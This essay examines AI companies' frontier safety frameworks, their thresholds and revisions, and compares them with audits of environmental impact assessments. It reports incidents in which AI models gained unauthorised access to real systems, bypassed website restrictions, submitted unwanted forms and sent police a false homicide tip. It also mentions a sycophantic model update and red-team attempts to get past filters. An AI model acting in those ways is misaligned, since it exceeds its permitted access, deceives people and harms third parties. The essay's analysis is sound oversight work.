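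People had also seen warning signs. One team noticed some of the behaviour in late May, and a security tool raised an alert on June 27, but on-call staff decided they didn't need to stop the evaluation, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A better risk category would not have fixed the failure to act on these signs. OpenAI has paused some training and now requires monitoring for all tests that give tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

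In July, Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 and an internal research model had gained unauthorised access to real systems during testing because a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the environment connected to the internet. In October the company disclosed more incidents, some involving government websites. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reported that Claude had submitted forms it should not have and bypassed restrictions on public data. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide, claiming to have seen someone matching a description.

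Anthropic considered these incidents less severe than earlier ones. Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that they happened in both tests and internal use, and that the company has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, far less capable than the models that come close to Anthropic's thresholds. Anthropic's misalignment category covers sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely. A false tip to the police doesn't fit that description well, but it could waste detectives' time or draw suspicion to an innocent person.

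### Damage that builds up

All of these cases involve an event that someone could report. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues that a catastrophe could also build up from many smaller disruptions. She calls this *accumulative* risk, as opposed to *decisive* risk, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system. In her scenario for 2040, manipulation, insecure systems, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights make one another worse. Society gradually loses its ability to recover, until a shock it could once have survived causes a collapse.

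The labs' frameworks are badly suited to harms that add up across companies, because each company assesses its own models, mostly one category at a time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten companies' products each reduce the time people spend checking what they read by 5%. Together they reduce it by about 40% (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60), but no company would see more than its own 5%.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a more specific mechanism. Governments need people as taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need them as workers. This gives ordinary people some influence even where their votes count for little. If AI does most of the work, institutions can ignore them. Each step might be sensible for whoever takes it, because a company that keeps its human staff could lose to a rival that replaces its staff with AI. People could end up powerless without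 any model disobeying an instruction, so even a perfect test for misalignment would not detect the danger.

Critics can reasonably reply that people would have capable AI too. A citizen's assistant could explain what was happening and help people organise while they still had the votes to stop it. Kulveit and colleagues worry that competition would put anyone who acted on such warnings at too great a disadvantage. Another objection is that people often keep their rights without being economically necessary. Pensioners vote, and Norway remained a democracy after oil made its government rich. But neither example is much like a society in which almost nobody's work is needed. Norway was already a democracy when it found the oil, and pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves.

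Kasirzadeh's argument also depends on damage building up faster than societies repair it. Officials reacted quickly to Grok's images, which is some evidence that societies do repair damage, at least when it is visible and has obvious victims. Slow changes in who holds power are much harder to notice. Governments could track some of them, such as changes in the share of national income that goes to workers, but if that share fell, it would be hard to say which company should do what. That is a good reason to leave these dangers out of a single company's thresholds, though it does not make them less likely.

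### What incident databases can show

The AI Incident Database, run by a nonprofit, collects reports, mostly news stories, of harm and near-harm from AI. Stanford's AI Index used the database to count 233 incidents in 2024, 56% more than the year before. MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to sort incidents from the same database into seven areas of risk, which overlap only slightly with the labs' categories.

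| MIT's area of risk | An example of an incident | Nearest category in the labs' frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | A wrongful arrest after a facial recognition error | None |
| Privacy and security | A chatbot that exposes private conversations | None |
| Misinformation | A court filing with invented cases | None |
| Malicious actors | A scam with a cloned voice, or a sexual deepfake | Weapons, cyberattacks and sometimes manipulation, but only at catastrophic scale |
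| Human-computer interaction | Emotional dependence on a chatbot | None |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Illustrators who lose work to image generators | None |
| AI system failures | A self-driving car crash | Misalignment and AI research, but not ordinary malfunctions |

Deepfakes and scams make up a large share of recent entries, while biological and nuclear weapons hardly appear at all. This doesn't show that the labs are worrying about the wrong things, because a count of incidents gives a scam and an epidemic the same weight, and the worst events may be too rare to have happened yet. A count of terrorist attacks in the United States up to 2000 would have consisted mostly of bombings and other attacks that killed few people or none. The attacks of September 11, 2001 then killed nearly 3,000 people, far more than all the attacks of the previous thirty years combined. The labs'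 safeguards may also partly explain the lack of biological attacks with AI.

The databases undercount common harms as well. Few people learn about a private conversation with a chatbot unless a family goes to court, and one entry can cover a single fake photograph or millions of them. Incident records are useful for finding harms that nobody has a category for, but they're a poor guide to how much effort each harm deserves.

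### Do the companies deal with the rest elsewhere?

The companies don't claim that their frameworks cover everything. When OpenAI dropped persuasion, its researcher Sandhini Agarwal told Axios, "This is not the be-all, end-all of safety at OpenAI." In a statement for the Paris AI summit that February, OpenAI (2025) said its platform safety teams write usage policies, monitor how people use its products and act against violations. The company also trains its models to follow its public *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how they should behave but acknowledges that production models do not yet fully do so.

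For self-harm, this answer is partly right. After the Raine lawsuit, OpenAI introduced parental controls and worked with more than 170 mental health experts. On its test of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the updated GPT-5 behaved as intended 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version. OpenAI also added emotional reliance to the standard tests it runs before releasing a model. This is progress, although OpenAI wrote and scored the tests itself.

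But most of it came late. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It admitted that some testers had felt something was off and that it had no specific test for this behaviour before release. In August it acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations, which a dependent user is likely to have. A usage policy also does little when the user is the person at risk. In its response to the Raines, OpenAI pointed out that its terms prohibit using ChatGPT for self-harm, but such terms are unlikely to deter a suicidal teenager.

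xAI's record is much worse. Its usage policy already banned pornographic depictions of real people and the sexualisation of children when Grok began producing the images. On January 9, 2026, after more than a week of them, X limited image generation on the site to paying subscribers, and about five days later it announced that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people into revealing clothing. In February, Reuters reporters found that Grok would still sometimes make sexualised images of people even when they told it that the subjects had not consented.

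## Do the thresholds decide what the labs do?

A frontier safety framework could fail in the same way as xAI's usage policy. One way to check is to look at what companies did when a model came close to a threshold. Anthropic and OpenAI added costly safeguards because of their thresholds. But both also made major safety decisions that no threshold required, and Anthropic has rewritten several thresholds as its models approached them.

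### Stronger safeguards in May 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 together, but applied its new ASL-3 protections only to Opus 4. Sonnet 4 stayed under the lighter ASL-2. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached a threshold then called CBRN-3, so it applied the stronger protections without waiting for proof. CBRN-3 was an earlier version of CB-1 that also covered radiological and nuclear weapons.

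This is fairly good evidence that the threshold mattered. Anthropic would probably have wanted some filter on dangerous biology anyway, but without a threshold it's hard to see why the company would have treated two models in the same launch differently. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it also began preparing when its newest model didn't need the protections, because it expected its next models to come closer to the threshold.

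Anthropic put real work into its safeguards. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes paying up to $26,000 to anyone who found a general way past its filters. In a public test of an earlier version, 339 people got past the filters on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons. Only four got past them on all eight, each taking an estimated 33 hours or more. The filters Anthropic later used were smaller, so they may have been easier to beat.

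The threshold didn't determine how much protection was enough. Anthropic's policy required it to make the model robust to "persistent attempts to misuse" it. The company interpreted this as requiring significant obstacles on the most likely routes to a weapon, and acknowledged that stricter readings were possible. On May 14 it had also narrowed the security half of the standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. Anthropic argued that attackers were more likely to get past the filters than to steal the model. That is plausible, but the company made the change in the same month that it first had to meet the standard.

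Anthropic had already let one promise lapse. In 2023 it committed to defining the next level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3, but it had not publicly done so when it released Opus 4, as *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* pointed out. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) also records that in March 2025 the company dropped a commitment to define the next level's evaluations in advance. Anthropic had therefore disclosed that change before the deadline, but a promise does little to constrain a company that can withdraw it just before it falls due.

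### Why OpenAI slowed down in 2026

After finding on August 7, 2026, that its model Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity, OpenAI quickly committed to slowing its release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that this could be the first time a leading AI company had made such a commitment about one of its own models over cyber concerns. But OpenAI was also still responding to the July breach of Hugging Face, which did not involve Astra, so some of what looks like compliance with a threshold was a reaction to the breach.

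| What OpenAI did | When | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Paused research runs in which its strongest models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet | Immediately after the breach | The breach |
| Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release | Before August 18, and probably by July 30 | Mainly the breach |
| Paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls | August 7 | The threshold |
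| Monitored all use of Astra with tools | August 7 | The threshold |
| Held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until August 28 | Probably both |

The threshold may not have started OpenAI's two-week pause. On August 18 the company named both the breach and the Astra finding as reasons for slowing down. But Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) had reported on July 30, a week before the Astra finding, that the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to its chief executive, Sam Altman. If Altman meant the same pause, the threshold can't have started it. On September 1 OpenAI also linked the two-week pause to the breach alone.

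The hold on the largest run is harder to attribute to either the breach or the threshold. OpenAI planned the run for future versions of Astra, and restarted it once new safety and security requirements were in place. Some of those requirements resulted from the breach, but OpenAI applied the strictest ones to Astra because of the threshold.

The steps that clearly followed from the threshold had substantial drawbacks. On August 18 a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold, and OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of whatever it monitored. OpenAI also limited access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities at launch. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted that these limits would also block some legitimate defensive work.

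OpenAI never fully stopped work on Astra, although its framework requires a halt after a Critical finding until the company has specified strong enough safeguards. It kept some training and testing going under stricter controls, and restarted the large run four days before it designated Astra as Critical. On the day of the designation, it also announced that the safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI could reply that it had been specifying those safeguards since August 7, which is all the framework requires. Even so, a company that makes the finding only once its safeguards are ready will never have to halt.

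The cyber threshold probably worked as well as it did because OpenAI could test something very close to the harm, which no company can safely do for a biological weapon. In one assessment, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them to run commands on the computer underneath. In another, it used a similar approach on a hardened operating system to get from an ordinary user's account to full control. These results closely match the threshold's wording and leave little room for argument.

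The responses to July's incidents depended more on each company's judgement. Anthropic's models had also broken into real systems that month, but the company did not pause as OpenAI had. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic argued that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that the temporary slowdowns were a good first step but the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions.

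### Big decisions without a threshold

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to offer Claude Mythos Preview to the public, because the model could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers and exploit them on its own. It gave access only to partners that would use the model for cyber defence. Anthropic stated in the system card that this decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The policy has no category for cyberattacks. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that earlier versions had at least listed cyber operations as an ability under assessment, but version 3.0 removed that reference six weeks before the Mythos announcement.

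The same system card concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview even though it had gone through all of its risk categories and found no reason there to do so. The decision reflects well on the company, which could have released the model if it had followed only its written thresholds. But it also exposes a flaw in the categories, which did not cover the main reason for concern about Anthropic's most capable model.

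Having no threshold also makes the release decision hard for outsiders to check. OpenAI had to explain how Astra compared with a published standard, but Anthropic had no such standard for when a model like Mythos Preview would be safe to release. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Claude Opus 4.8* that handling cyber risk entirely outside the policy was "more than a little nuts", even if it worked out in practice.

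Anthropic announced another such decision on November 30, 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. He wanted the time for work on security and alignment, and said no incident had prompted the delay. The delay may be connected to Anthropic's announcement 20 days earlier that it had met its AI research threshold, but a delay is not among the measures that threshold triggers.

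Under version 3.4 of the policy, Anthropic promises to delay in only two situations, both involving models at about the level of the AI research threshold. In one, Anthropic has a clear lead over every competitor. In the other, all its competitors at that level can make a strong case that their models are safe, and Anthropic can't yet match them. Since April the policy has also made explicit that Anthropic remains free to pause in other circumstances, and Anthropic seems to have used that freedom for the November delay. This freedom lets a company be more careful than its rules require, but outsiders can't hold it to doing so again.

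### Two wordings of CB-2

Anthropic changed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons on May 26, 2026, two days before it published the system card for Claude Opus 4.8.

| Part of the threshold | Old wording (version 3.1) | New wording (version 3.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets help | Threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes |
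| How much help | The model can "significantly help" them | The model can "functionally substitute" for one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists |
| With what | Creating or obtaining a weapon, and deploying it | Novel development, from design through to dissemination |
| How bad the harm could be | Far beyond past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

In the system card for Opus 4.8, Anthropic described the new text as a clarification of what it had always meant, but in the policy's version history it wrote that the change "revises" the threshold to track the danger better. thezvi considers "revises" the honest word and calls the new threshold strictly harder to reach.

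A hypothetical AI model illustrates the change. Suppose a team with several million dollars and a few recent PhDs wants to make a new pathogen far deadlier than COVID-19. With the tools of 2023, it has a 1% chance of success, which would rise to 10% if it could recruit a world-leading specialist. With the new model and no specialist, it has a 4% chance.

Most people would call a fourfold increase significant help, so the model crosses the old threshold. It doesn't cross the new one, because it is a poor substitute for the specialist. But if five such teams tried, the model would still raise the chance that at least one succeeds from about 5% to about 18%.

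Suppose that the model raises the team's chance to 10%, as much as the specialist would, but that the pathogen would be about as bad as COVID-19. This model crosses the new threshold but not the old one, which covered only much worse weapons. So thezvi is not quite right that the new threshold is strictly harder to reach. Anthropic's new threshold requires more help from the model, but it also covers less harmful weapons. The first change probably matters more in practice, because a model is likely to speed up expert teams long before it can replace a leading specialist.

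Anthropic has a decent case that it didn't move the threshold to suit a particular model. It had already admitted in April, in the card for Mythos Preview, that on "a very literal reading" many models gave significant help, because they made such teams more productive in general. It said it meant a much larger change, like constant access to a world-leading expert, and would probably revise the text. It also pointed out that an older version of the policy had described the threshold in similar terms. If the threshold always meant a change that large, the model that gives a 4% chance never crossed it.

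But outsiders could only go by what Anthropic had published, and few would have guessed that "significantly help" meant doing the job of one of the world's best specialists. thezvi also doubts that the need for such a specialist is the only obstacle that matters, since a well-funded state might manage with a group of second-tier virologists. If so, a model could greatly raise the danger by removing several smaller obstacles, even if it couldn't replace the specialist.

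Anthropic also had fairly little to gain from the change. A CB-2 finding would mainly have extended protections that its strongest models already had. The change let Anthropic avoid some extra filtering and an alarming headline, but it would not have faced a pause either way.

### The rewrite of February 2026

That was partly because Anthropic had already removed the harsher consequences. Before version 3.0 of its policy, it had committed to pausing development and release if it could not put the required protections in place before a model reached the next level. On February 24, 2026, it replaced that commitment with modest plans of its own, stricter recommendations for the whole industry, regular Risk Reports and a public list of safety goals.

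In its announcement, Anthropic credited the old policy with pushing it to build better filters and with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks. It also explained why it thought the policy could not continue. Its models had clearly come close to some thresholds, but the tests could not show whether they had crossed them, a situation Anthropic called a "zone of ambiguity". It could add safeguards as a precaution, but its uncertainty left it with a weak case for asking governments or rivals to act too.

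The other reasons concerned the rest of the world. Governments had moved slowly, and American politics had turned towards competition and growth. A company on its own might be unable to provide some of the protections for the highest levels. Anthropic cited RAND, which judged that its own top level of security, meant to stop the most capable states from stealing a model, is not currently possible. Anthropic could have defined its higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

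Incentives were also a problem, as Williams and Freund describe. If a finding would trigger very expensive measures or a pause, a company has a reason not to make it. The more serious the consequences of meeting a threshold, the less anyone can trust the company's word that a model is below it. Anthropic's later behaviour fits this argument, since it announced in November that it had met the AI research threshold, when doing so no longer threatened to stop its work. This is weak evidence, though, because the announcement was in a securities filing, where Anthropic had legal reasons to disclose risks to investors.

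Critics accused Anthropic of breaking its word. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi argued that people had made important decisions based on the old promises, and that the new policy has no check that a model must pass before release. Anthropic now recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety at each threshold, but each company judges its own argument until someone else has the power to decide. thezvi doubts that this would stop any release the company would otherwise have allowed.

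Whether Anthropic broke a promise depends partly on the wording of its earlier policies. The original policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. From October 2024, a footnote also let it lower its protections if a rival passed the same threshold without equivalent ones. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast". Williams and Freund note that Anthropic failed to correct that impression. Anthropic benefited from looking more tightly bound than it was, so the complaint is fair even if the footnote technically allowed the change.

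Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first, mostly because of the pause, but came to see it more favourably. They thought it better for a company to be honest about its limits than to keep a commitment it would not follow, and they valued the Risk Reports, which also cover models that Anthropic uses only internally. Anthropic didn't lower the protections it already had. But Williams and Freund worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the extra reporting.

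Anthropic's removal of the entry-level researcher threshold looks worse than its other changes. Under the old policy, if a model reached that threshold, Anthropic had to publish a case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. Anthropic removed the threshold two weeks after acknowledging that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had reached it, and kept only the much higher threshold for a dramatic acceleration of research. Anthropic had already committed to reporting on the risk of sabotage by its strongest models, which partly overlapped with the old requirement, but it gave up a specific duty just as that duty was becoming likely to apply.

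### Correction or convenience?

A company should be able to fix a bad threshold. If "significantly help" covers a model that only tidies a team's spreadsheets, the threshold doesn't track the danger, and keeping it would waste effort. But a company mostly notices such faults when a model nears the threshold, which is also when it has the most to gain from changing it.

One useful check on a changed threshold is whether earlier models would get a different result. When Anthropic changed CB-2, it argued that its earlier reasons for placing models below the old threshold would also place them below the new one. This is easy to show, since the new threshold requires a model to provide more help. It is harder to show that a model that falls below the new threshold would also have fallen below the old one. thezvi wanted Anthropic to state explicitly if Opus 4.8 crossed the old threshold but not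 the new one, though he understood that it did not. Anthropic's evidence on this was indirect, because it relied on a comparison with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged under its own generous reading of the old wording.

It would be more convincing if Anthropic published results under both the old and new thresholds for the first few models after a change, and explained any difference. If a model crossed only the old threshold, readers could judge whether Anthropic had removed a false alarm or a real warning. In the invented example, they would learn that the danger had nearly quadrupled.

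How much a change lets the company avoid also matters. The CB-2 change let Anthropic avoid relatively little, while removing the entry-level researcher threshold freed it from having to publish a case for safety. Even small changes can be hard to judge. In 2024, Anthropic finished one round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, then extended the interval to six months, saying the short interval had led to rushed testing. That may well be true, and better tests in the following years would support it, but the longer interval also made another missed deadline less likely.

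Finally, a correction should sometimes make a threshold easier to reach. CB-2 passes this check partly because of its lower bar for harm. The AI research threshold has mostly become harder to reach. In July 2026 Anthropic specified that a steady pace of progress would not count as a dramatic acceleration, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. Suppose a company's models gain 12 points a year on a capability index, the same as in earlier years, but would now gain only 6 without AI's help. AI has doubled the pace, but Anthropic would not count this. Its reason is that the threshold is meant to catch runaway growth, and a steady pace is some evidence against that. But the people overseeing those models would still face twice as much progress as they would have without AI.

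## How well did environmental assessments predict actual damage?

Governments used thresholds to manage dangerous projects long before AI companies did. The US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major decisions before making them, and many other governments have copied it. The political scientist Paul Culhane reports in Environment Canada's *Audit and Evaluation in Environmental Assessment and Management* (1987) that 75 agencies wrote 10,475 full studies, known as *environmental impact statements*, in the law's first decade. Researchers can check a study's predictions once the dam or highway has been in use for a few years, whereas nobody can compare an AI company's finding with an epidemic that hasn't happened. The few researchers who have checked found that assessors were seldom clearly wrong, partly because many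 of their predictions were too vague to be proved wrong.

### From a proposal to a decision

A company that wants to dig a copper mine beside a river on federal land needs a federal agency's approval, so NEPA applies. The agency is legally responsible for the assessment, but the company's choices affect almost every step. Sometimes the agency is the developer, as when the Army Corps of Engineers builds a dam.

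The agency first decides what kind of assessment the project needs, a step called *screening*. As Dobkin (2025) explains in *NEPA Narrowed*, routine actions such as maintaining existing buildings can qualify for an exclusion. If the effects are unknown, as with a small visitor centre, the agency writes a short *environmental assessment*. If this leads to a *finding of no significant impact*, the process ends. If the agency expects a significant impact, it must write a full impact statement, as it usually does for highways and large mines. A mining company has some influence over which kind of assessment is required, because it decides how big a mine to propose.

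The next step is *scoping*, which means choosing which effects to study, over what area and for how many years. The agency must also compare the project with alternatives, including doing nothing. It often starts from the company's stated purpose for the project. If that purpose is to mine a particular deposit, a mine somewhere else isn't an alternative.

For the *prediction*, specialists estimate how the river would change with and without the mine. They depend on the company for details such as how much water the mine will pump. The company often pays them too, and since 2023 US law has let a company write the assessment itself under the agency's supervision.

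The agency then judges whether each effect is *significant*. It can compare the predicted level of copper in the water with a legal limit. There may be no agreed limit for a spoiled view or the loss of elk winter range, so assessors use their professional judgement.

*Mitigation* covers measures that avoid, reduce or make up for damage, such as a plant that treats a mine's waste water. The company normally proposes these measures, and assessors judge the significance of any damage they expect to remain.

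For a full environmental impact statement, the agency publishes a draft, takes comments from the public and other agencies, and then makes its decision. NEPA allows it to approve a mine that would ruin a river, as long as it has properly considered the damage, though other laws may forbid it. The developer of a new AI model both assesses the model and decides whether to approve it.

### Comparing predictions with results

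Culhane's team drew a random sample of 150 statements that agencies filed between 1974 and 1978. From these they chose 29 projects to visit, including dams, harbours, highways, power plants and housing. The statements for those projects contained 1,105 forecasts. Fewer than a quarter quantified the effect, and only one gave a numerical probability.

The team then tried to find out what had happened in 239 cases. Adequate measurements existed for only 53%. For the rest, the researchers checked whether someone had done what was promised, or relied on interviews and documents. They had planned a statistical test of accuracy, but the forecasts were too varied and vague for it, so they rated each one by hand. A "close" rating meant perfect or very good accuracy.

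| How the outcome compared with the forecast | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Close, or complicated but basically accurate | 69 | 29% |
| Within the range of a vague forecast | 64 | 27% |
| Obvious from the start, not yet due, or no effect forecast and none clearly found | 21 | 9% |
| Partly or unclearly inaccurate, for example the wrong size | 65 | 27% |
| Clearly inconsistent, or harmful and barely anticipated | 20 | 8% |

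Assessors were clearly wrong in fewer than a tenth of cases but clearly right in fewer than a third. Culhane deliberately chose the double negative "not inaccurate" to describe this record.

One of the failures involved a Virginia housing estate next to a police firing range. In the 1977 statement, the assessors wrote that there was "no possibility that projectiles would overshoot the range". In April 1983 a few dozen stray bullets hit houses and gardens there. This claim could at least be proved wrong. In another statement, for an apartment development in St. Paul, Minnesota, assessors predicted that the schools had "sufficient capacity" for any new pupils. That would have held whether enrolment at the local school fell or nearly doubled. Culhane pointed out that the school forecast was sensible, and a planner who only needed to know whether to build another school could have used it. But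 researchers can't learn much about assessors' accuracy from such forecasts.

Controversial forecasts were less accurate than forecasts overall. On Culhane's four-point scale, they averaged 2.29, compared with 2.80 for all 239 forecasts, and none was rated "close". This may be because people argue most about effects that are hard to predict, but it is still a poor result for assessments that are supposed to inform those arguments.

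The team also interviewed 120 people who knew the projects and heard of only three effects that the statements had missed completely, two of them minor and beneficial. Some of this good record may be due to a lack of monitoring. People rarely notice a slow loss of fish or insects unless someone is counting them, and the team found measurements over time for only nine biological effects.

British results look better, but many of the predictions could not be checked. *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects* (Wood, Dipper and Jones, 2000) used site visits, interviews and documents to examine 865 predictions for 28 projects. It rated 79% of the checkable predictions as "accurate" or "nearly accurate", and found only six effects that nobody had predicted. But 377 of the predictions, or 44%, could not be checked, mainly because data were missing, the wording was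 vague or the time for the effect had not come. The true share of accurate or nearly accurate predictions could therefore be anywhere from 44%, if all the unchecked predictions were wrong, to 88%, if they were all right.

The ecologist Ralf Buckley's 1991 audit in Australia had the least favorable results of the three. Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Who's assessing the assessments* reports that Buckley reviewed 181 impact statements and found the predictions less than 50% accurate. That figure is an average of how close the measured effects came to the predicted ones, not the share of predictions that were right. A prediction of 50 tonnes of dust would count as 50% accurate if the project produced 100. A prediction could therefore get the direction right and lead to sensible precautions but still score badly. These percentages don't show that British assessors are better than Australian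 ones, because the researchers were measuring different things.

There have been few other checks. *Environmental auditing*, an audit of artificial waterways in Western Australia, reported encouraging results on accuracy, but many of the predictions could not be tested because of a lack of monitoring. Lincoln Smith (1991) observed in *Environmental impact assessment* that scientists predicting effects on life in rivers and seas mostly have to do so without ever testing their predictions after the development. *Dealing with uncertainty in impact assessment*, from EIANZ, a professional body for environmental practitioners in Australia and New Zealand, counts only "a handful of studies" that have tried to verify predictions.

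These audits are also weak evidence about rare disasters, which AI companies worry about most. Tsuda notes that NEPA leaves a gap on how agencies should evaluate uncertain or improbable effects. A few hundred ordinary effects on noise, traffic and soil would probably not include a one-in-a-thousand catastrophe, even if assessors had badly misjudged its odds.

### Thresholds that assessors cross and excuse

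In *The Insignificance of Thresholds in Environmental Impact Assessment*, Murray, Wong and colleagues (2018) examined how assessors treated predictions of harm in ten recent assessments from British Columbia, Canada, including the one for the Northern Gateway oil pipeline. Assessors there choose "valued components" to study, such as air quality or a salmon population, but they used numerical thresholds for fewer than 10% of them. Whenever they expected a project to exceed a threshold, they found a reason to call the effect insignificant.

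Some of the reasons were defensible. One was that the effect would cover a small area or last a short time, and a day of dust above the limit is clearly less serious than a decade of it. Another was that pollution already exceeded the threshold. If a valley's air is over the limit before a mine opens and the mine adds 1%, the mine is hardly the main cause. But if assessors always accept this reason, places lose the protection of a threshold once they are badly polluted, which is presumably when they need it most.

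Assessors also cited uncertainty in their models and sometimes replaced a threshold with a looser one. With Claude Opus 4, by contrast, Anthropic treated uncertainty as a reason for stronger protections, which is a better approach. Replacing a threshold more closely resembles Anthropic's changes to its own thresholds, though Anthropic made those in a published policy, not during an assessment.

Jackie Lerner and Kai Chan, two members of Murray's team, blamed the way developers hire assessors. In UBC Science's *New environmental assessment law is an opportunity to put public trust back*, Lerner said that a government's conclusions typically match the assessors' statement, and Chan proposed that regulators choose the consultants while developers still pay. This explanation is plausible because a consultant who keeps finding significant effects may get less work. But the study didn't compare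 company-paid assessors with independent ones, so it can't show that payment was the cause.

*Response to Critique of "The Insignificance of Thresholds in Environmental Impact Assessment"* (Singh, Lerner and colleagues, 2019) lists the complaints in a published critique of the study, including that the study defamed practitioners and that its aim was to turn assessment into a scientific enterprise. The second complaint has some merit, because whether an effect matters depends partly on what people value, and a number can't settle that. Ten assessments from one province are also a small sample. But if judgement added something to the thresholds, we would expect assessors sometimes to confirm that a crossed threshold was serious, and in these ten assessments they never did.

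### Promised mitigation

*Scientific shortcomings in environmental impact statements internationally* (Singh, Lerner and colleagues, 2020), by much of the same team, examined 68 statements from British Columbia, California, the Mexican state of Veracruz, Brazil, England and Wales, Queensland and New Zealand. Most were for projects that began the assessment process between 2012 and 2015. The median number of significant effects per project was two.

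Assessors relied heavily on promised mitigation. In 19% of the statements, they judged significance both before and after mitigation. They proposed measures for 447 significant effects in these statements, and judged that the measures would make 425 of them (95%) insignificant and leave 22 significant.

Singh and colleagues found no statement that documented both how effective the mitigation would be and how uncertain that estimate was. Many of the measures may work well. For example, a company that fits a standard filter to a chimney can be fairly confident about the result. But if each of the 425 measures had a 90% chance of working, about 43 would fail, and the true number of significant effects would be about 65, three times the number in the statements.

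At some mines, the rock produces acid when air and water reach it, and the acid can carry metals into rivers for decades or centuries after the mine closes. Nine of the statements were for mines with this risk, and all nine proposed ways to prevent or treat the acid. Most considered only the first four years after closure or less, and just one covered a period as long as the scientific literature suggests. The other eight predictions could all be right for the years they covered and still miss most of the damage.

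In some statements it was unclear what the company had promised. Typically, between 5% and 11% of the measures included phrases such as "where feasible" or "will attempt". SaferAI's raters had the same complaint about AI companies' frameworks.

A more favourable explanation for the low number of significant effects is that developers may drop or redesign the worst projects before anyone writes a statement. Singh and colleagues can't rule this out. However, it doesn't explain the 425 effects, because assessors had already judged those projects significantly harmful without mitigation.

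AI companies' frameworks have an advantage over environmental assessments because they rate a danger separately from its safeguards. When OpenAI adds safeguards to a model with High biological capability, it still calls the model High, so readers can see that the danger exists and that controlling it depends on the safeguards. An environmental assessor who writes "not significant after mitigation" combines the two judgements, and someone who reads only that conclusion may never learn that there was a danger to control.

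### Avoiding the full statement

In the United States, promised mitigation can also determine whether an agency writes a full statement. If an agency expects a significant effect, it can add enough mitigation to bring the predicted effect below the threshold and then issue a finding of no significant impact. Lawyers call this a *mitigated finding*. It matters because in the 1990s federal agencies wrote roughly a hundred short assessments for every full statement.

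Suppose a mine would release 130 kilograms of copper into a river each year, and anything over 100 counts as significant. If a treatment plant is expected to remove a quarter of the copper, the predicted release falls to 97.5 kilograms and the agency can stop at the short assessment. If the plant removes only a fifth, the river gets 104 kilograms and the agency should have written the full statement, but nobody would know unless someone measured the copper.

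Karkkainen (2002), in *Toward a smarter NEPA*, sees both a benefit and a fault in mitigated findings. Full statements are slow and expensive, and agencies pad them to protect themselves in court. The threat of having to write one therefore works as a "penalty default", an outcome so unattractive that agencies reduce the harm to avoid it. In the example, the river gets about 30 kilograms less copper a year because the agency wanted to avoid writing a full statement. Critics complain that mitigated findings go against NEPA's aim of full disclosure, but the reduction in pollution is probably worth more than the extra documentation.

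The fault is that NEPA, as Karkkainen describes it, doesn't require anyone to monitor the result. An agency gets credit for the mitigation when it predicts that the treatment plant will work, whether or not it does. The agency also has no reason under NEPA to reduce the harm much below the threshold. A plant that removed 90% of the copper would be far better for the fish than one that removed 25%, but both would lead to the same finding.

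### Many projects, each below the threshold

*Cumulative effects* are the combined effects of many projects. For example, a river might be able to lose up to 20% of its natural flow before its fish population collapses, and a rule might treat any project taking less than 2% as insignificant. If fifteen farms and mines each apply to take 1.8%, the rule would treat every project as insignificant, even though together they would take 27%.

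| Projects approved | Largest single share | Total taken | Finding for the latest project |
|---|---|---|---|
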